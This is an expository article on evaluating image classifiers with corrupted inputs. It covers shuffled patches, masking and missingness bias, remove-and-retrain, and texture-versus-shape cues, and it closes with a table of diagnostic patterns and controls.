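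The edges between shuffled patches mainly affect accuracy curves from frozen networks. When a network is retrained, the grid appears in every training image regardless of label, so the network can learn to ignore it. Vision transformers have a related problem when patch boundaries fall inside the squares that the network uses as tokens.

### Damage that resembles the training

The two ResNet-50s in these tables have the same architecture, but on the 6 by 6 shuffle one kept 28% of its accuracy and the other kept 62%. Standard training altered the photographs only by cropping and flipping them. Training with the modern recipe lasted six times as long and added stronger augmentations, including CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out part of an image. Burgert and colleagues warn that such augmentations resemble the corruptions used in the test.

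The networks' training settings suggest that overlap between training augmentation and test corruption matters. Of the 12 networks the researchers tested, the eight trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. CutMix produces straight artificial edges and incomplete objects, so training with it could plausibly teach a network to tolerate a shuffle. But the networks also differ in size, design and training data, and the researchers pieced together some settings from several sources. Training one architecture with and without CutMix would be a proper test.

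The same problem arises when researchers compare an ordinary classifier with a more robust one. If the robust classifier was trained with stronger augmentation, its frozen corrupted accuracy may be higher even if it relies on the background just as much.

### Natural, medical and satellite images

The information lost by shuffling an image's patches also depends on what defines the classes. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of natural photographs, medical images and satellite images, using only cropping and flipping as augmentation. They then tested the frozen networks on images with shuffled patches, smoothed texture or no colour. The natural-image networks started from ImageNet weights and the others were trained from scratch, but the overall pattern was similar when all started from ImageNet weights.

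On natural photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and loss of colour had little effect. Loss of colour was damaging on most of the medical datasets, including tissue slides, blood cells and skin lesions, but the chest X-rays were already grey. Satellite classifiers lost the most accuracy from smoothing, and shuffling affected them less than it affected the natural-image classifiers. This makes sense because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline.

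A shuffle that is a reasonable semantic corruption for birds may leave most of the true content in a satellite image. The effect of shuffling also varies between ImageNet classes, which an average over all classes hides. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing for 88% of the classes, but classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

A shallow curve also doesn't show whether the surviving cue is genuine. A tissue classifier that keeps its accuracy after shuffling may be using the colour and texture of the cells, or the hospital's stain, which Gao and colleagues treated as spurious. Telling these apart requires data in which the stain does not predict the label.

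### Blacked-out pixels

Masking raises a similar problem, since a black square is also a visible object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they removed more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These classes reasonably describe a picture covered in black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the object.

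The researchers call this effect missingness bias. It occurred even when they removed the least important regions first, so loss of the object can't be the main cause. Filling the gaps with the average colour, a random colour or random noise produced much the same result. Blurring the regions instead reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify objects in completely blurred photographs, so blurring doesn't remove all the content.

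A vision transformer can avoid the problem because it processes an image as a set of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the removed regions and kept the position information of the others. The transformer then usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when they discard the masked tokens.

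The benefit comes partly from using a transformer and partly from dropping the tokens. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, a transformer that received black patches was less biased than the ResNet-50 but more biased than one with the tokens removed. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found this bias in a transformer they had fine-tuned to detect brain tumours in scans. Blacking out irrelevant regions could change the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible.

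They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{k} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked images. If a model divides intact scans equally between "tumour" and "healthy" but calls 90% of the masked ones healthy, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Such a model can be at most 60% accurate on masked scans when half the patients have tumours, because it must miss at least four fifths of the tumours.

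This number can overstate bias. If the mask hides the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible answer, but the shift towards it still counts as bias. Sridhar and colleagues found that the skew persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely, so loss of the tumour is a less plausible cause. The number can also miss errors, since a model can make many new mistakes without changing how often it predicts each class.

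Their remedy keeps the model frozen and trains a linear function of its outputs, so that the corrected answers on masked images match the model's answers on intact ones. With two classes, this function has only six adjustable numbers. Across several medical tasks, the correction reduced the bias and was often competitive with retraining. It could also help explain why a frozen model scores low. If this simple correction restores accuracy on new images, the outputs must still have contained the evidence needed to classify them, and the low score came largely from a skew towards one class. If accuracy stays low, the cause is still unknown.

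### Removing and retraining

The usual way to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images is to remove pixels from the training images too, train a new model on them, and test it on images altered the same way. Hooker and colleagues developed this procedure, called remove-and-retrain, to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels should reduce the retrained model's accuracy faster than removing pixels at random.

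Their random baseline shows that a frozen network's accuracy curve can greatly understate how much information remains in corrupted images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a frozen ResNet-50 dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.5%. On the rescaled axis, the frozen score is about 1% and the retrained score is 83%.

In a second experiment, they built artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative inputs. Because they knew which inputs mattered, this is unusually clear evidence that retraining corrects the error.

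However, as Jain and colleagues point out, retraining produces a different network from the one researchers wanted to understand. In their own version of the procedure, they train a single network on images with half of the patches randomly removed, then test it at different levels of damage. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less often than the original when they removed patches.

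Redundant features also make accuracy hard to interpret. If a bird's head and wings each identify it, a classifier retrained on images without the head won't lose accuracy, even if the original classifier used only the head. Hooker and colleagues therefore removed pixels in several steps and looked for the point where accuracy dropped sharply.

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls this class information leakage and discusses ROAD, a remedy that makes the mask harder to detect by filling the gaps with noisy estimates instead of a fixed colour. Random shuffling avoids the problem because the order of the patches is unrelated to the label, but a network can still learn from a mask that follows an organ's outline.

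### Two curves from 2026

In the picture-generator study, accuracy hardly fell across patch sizes when the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 for each size. The pictures came from four generators, so chance was 25%.

| Patch size (pixels) | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| intact image | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.43% | 99% |
| 16 | 97.02% | 96% |
| 8 | 92.49% | 90% |

Accuracy on the birds is far lower, at 19% with patch size 7, because their labels depend more on shape. For the generators, texture alone is nearly enough, since a small network given only 38 texture measurements was 99.8% accurate.

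Texture is a strong candidate for the cue that survives shuffling, but the curve alone can't rule out colour and brightness. A network trained on pictures reduced to 2 by 2 pixels was still 84.7% accurate, and such pictures contain little more than average colour and brightness, which shuffling also preserves. Converting the pictures to grey and equalising their brightness before shuffling would show how much of the 92.49% accuracy depends on colour and brightness.

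People did poorly at this task. Given intact pictures from two generators, they chose the right source 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while a ResNet-50 was almost perfect on the same pairs. Human recognition can therefore mislead in both directions, since people recognised shuffled objects that a standard network missed but overlooked differences that a network found easily.

The other recent example is *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026), which compared networks that had learned to prefer shape in different ways. One had trained on ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Another had learned partly from a model trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness and therefore emphasises contours. Both were ResNet-34s.

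On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the ordinary network followed shape in 21% of its shape-or-texture decisions, the network trained on repainted photographs in 43%, and the network with event-camera training in 38%. As shuffling destroyed shape, only the event-camera network's accuracy fell faster than the ordinary network's. The curve for the network trained on repainted photographs resembled the ordinary one, even though that network followed shape most often.

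The resemblance doesn't show that the network trained on repainted photographs uses the same features as the ordinary one. It may rely on shape when shape and texture conflict, yet still be able to use texture when shape is missing. Its high shape score may also be partly an artefact, since the same repainting procedure produced both the conflicting pictures and its training images. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs increased reliance on shape when the two conflict but had little effect on the ability to use arrangement. Across their 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

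The event-camera network loses more accuracy than an ordinary network when patches are shuffled, which Kihara and colleagues interpret as dependence on large-scale shape. A version with stronger training kept 53% of its accuracy on a 4 by 4 shuffle, while an ordinary network with the same training kept 71%. But a network that has learned to respond to contours could also be especially sensitive to the false contours between patches. The event-camera network also did worse than the ordinary one under severe pixelation, which creates block edges without moving anything. Kihara and colleagues found the same steep fall when they rotated each patch in place, but rotation produces false edges too, so this result can't rule out sensitivity to them. Pasting the false edges onto intact images, as Burgert and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

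### Common patterns and how to test them

| Pattern | Possible causes | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained accuracy stays high as patches shrink | Texture or colour defines the label; a spurious cue survives; small parts of the object survive | Balance the suspected cue across labels; remove colour before shuffling |
| Retrained accuracy falls to chance | The information is gone; the network or training set is too small to extract it | Try other architectures and more data; check that the network can learn a known cue from the same images |
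| Retrained accuracy stays above chance behind a mask | Evidence lies outside the mask; the outline reveals the label | Train on silhouettes of the mask; use one fixed mask for every image |
| Frozen accuracy falls but retrained accuracy stays high | The damage is unfamiliar; the original classifier used features that are now missing | Include random damage in training, then remove the suspected feature separately |
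| Frozen accuracy falls steeply on fine grids | The arrangement matters; the network reacts to edges; patches cut across a transformer's tokens | Paste the edges onto intact images; align patches with tokens |
| Frozen accuracy stays high | Local cues are sufficient; training included similar damage | Retrain the same architecture without the overlapping augmentations |
| Predictions shift towards a few classes | The network reacts to the mask; the mask hides evidence for the other classes | Mask only irrelevant regions; drop tokens instead of blacking out pixels |
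| Two classifiers have similar frozen curves | They use the same features; they differ on intact images but cope equally well with damage | Test both on pictures with the same patches in different arrangements, and on images where the suspected cue contradicts the label |
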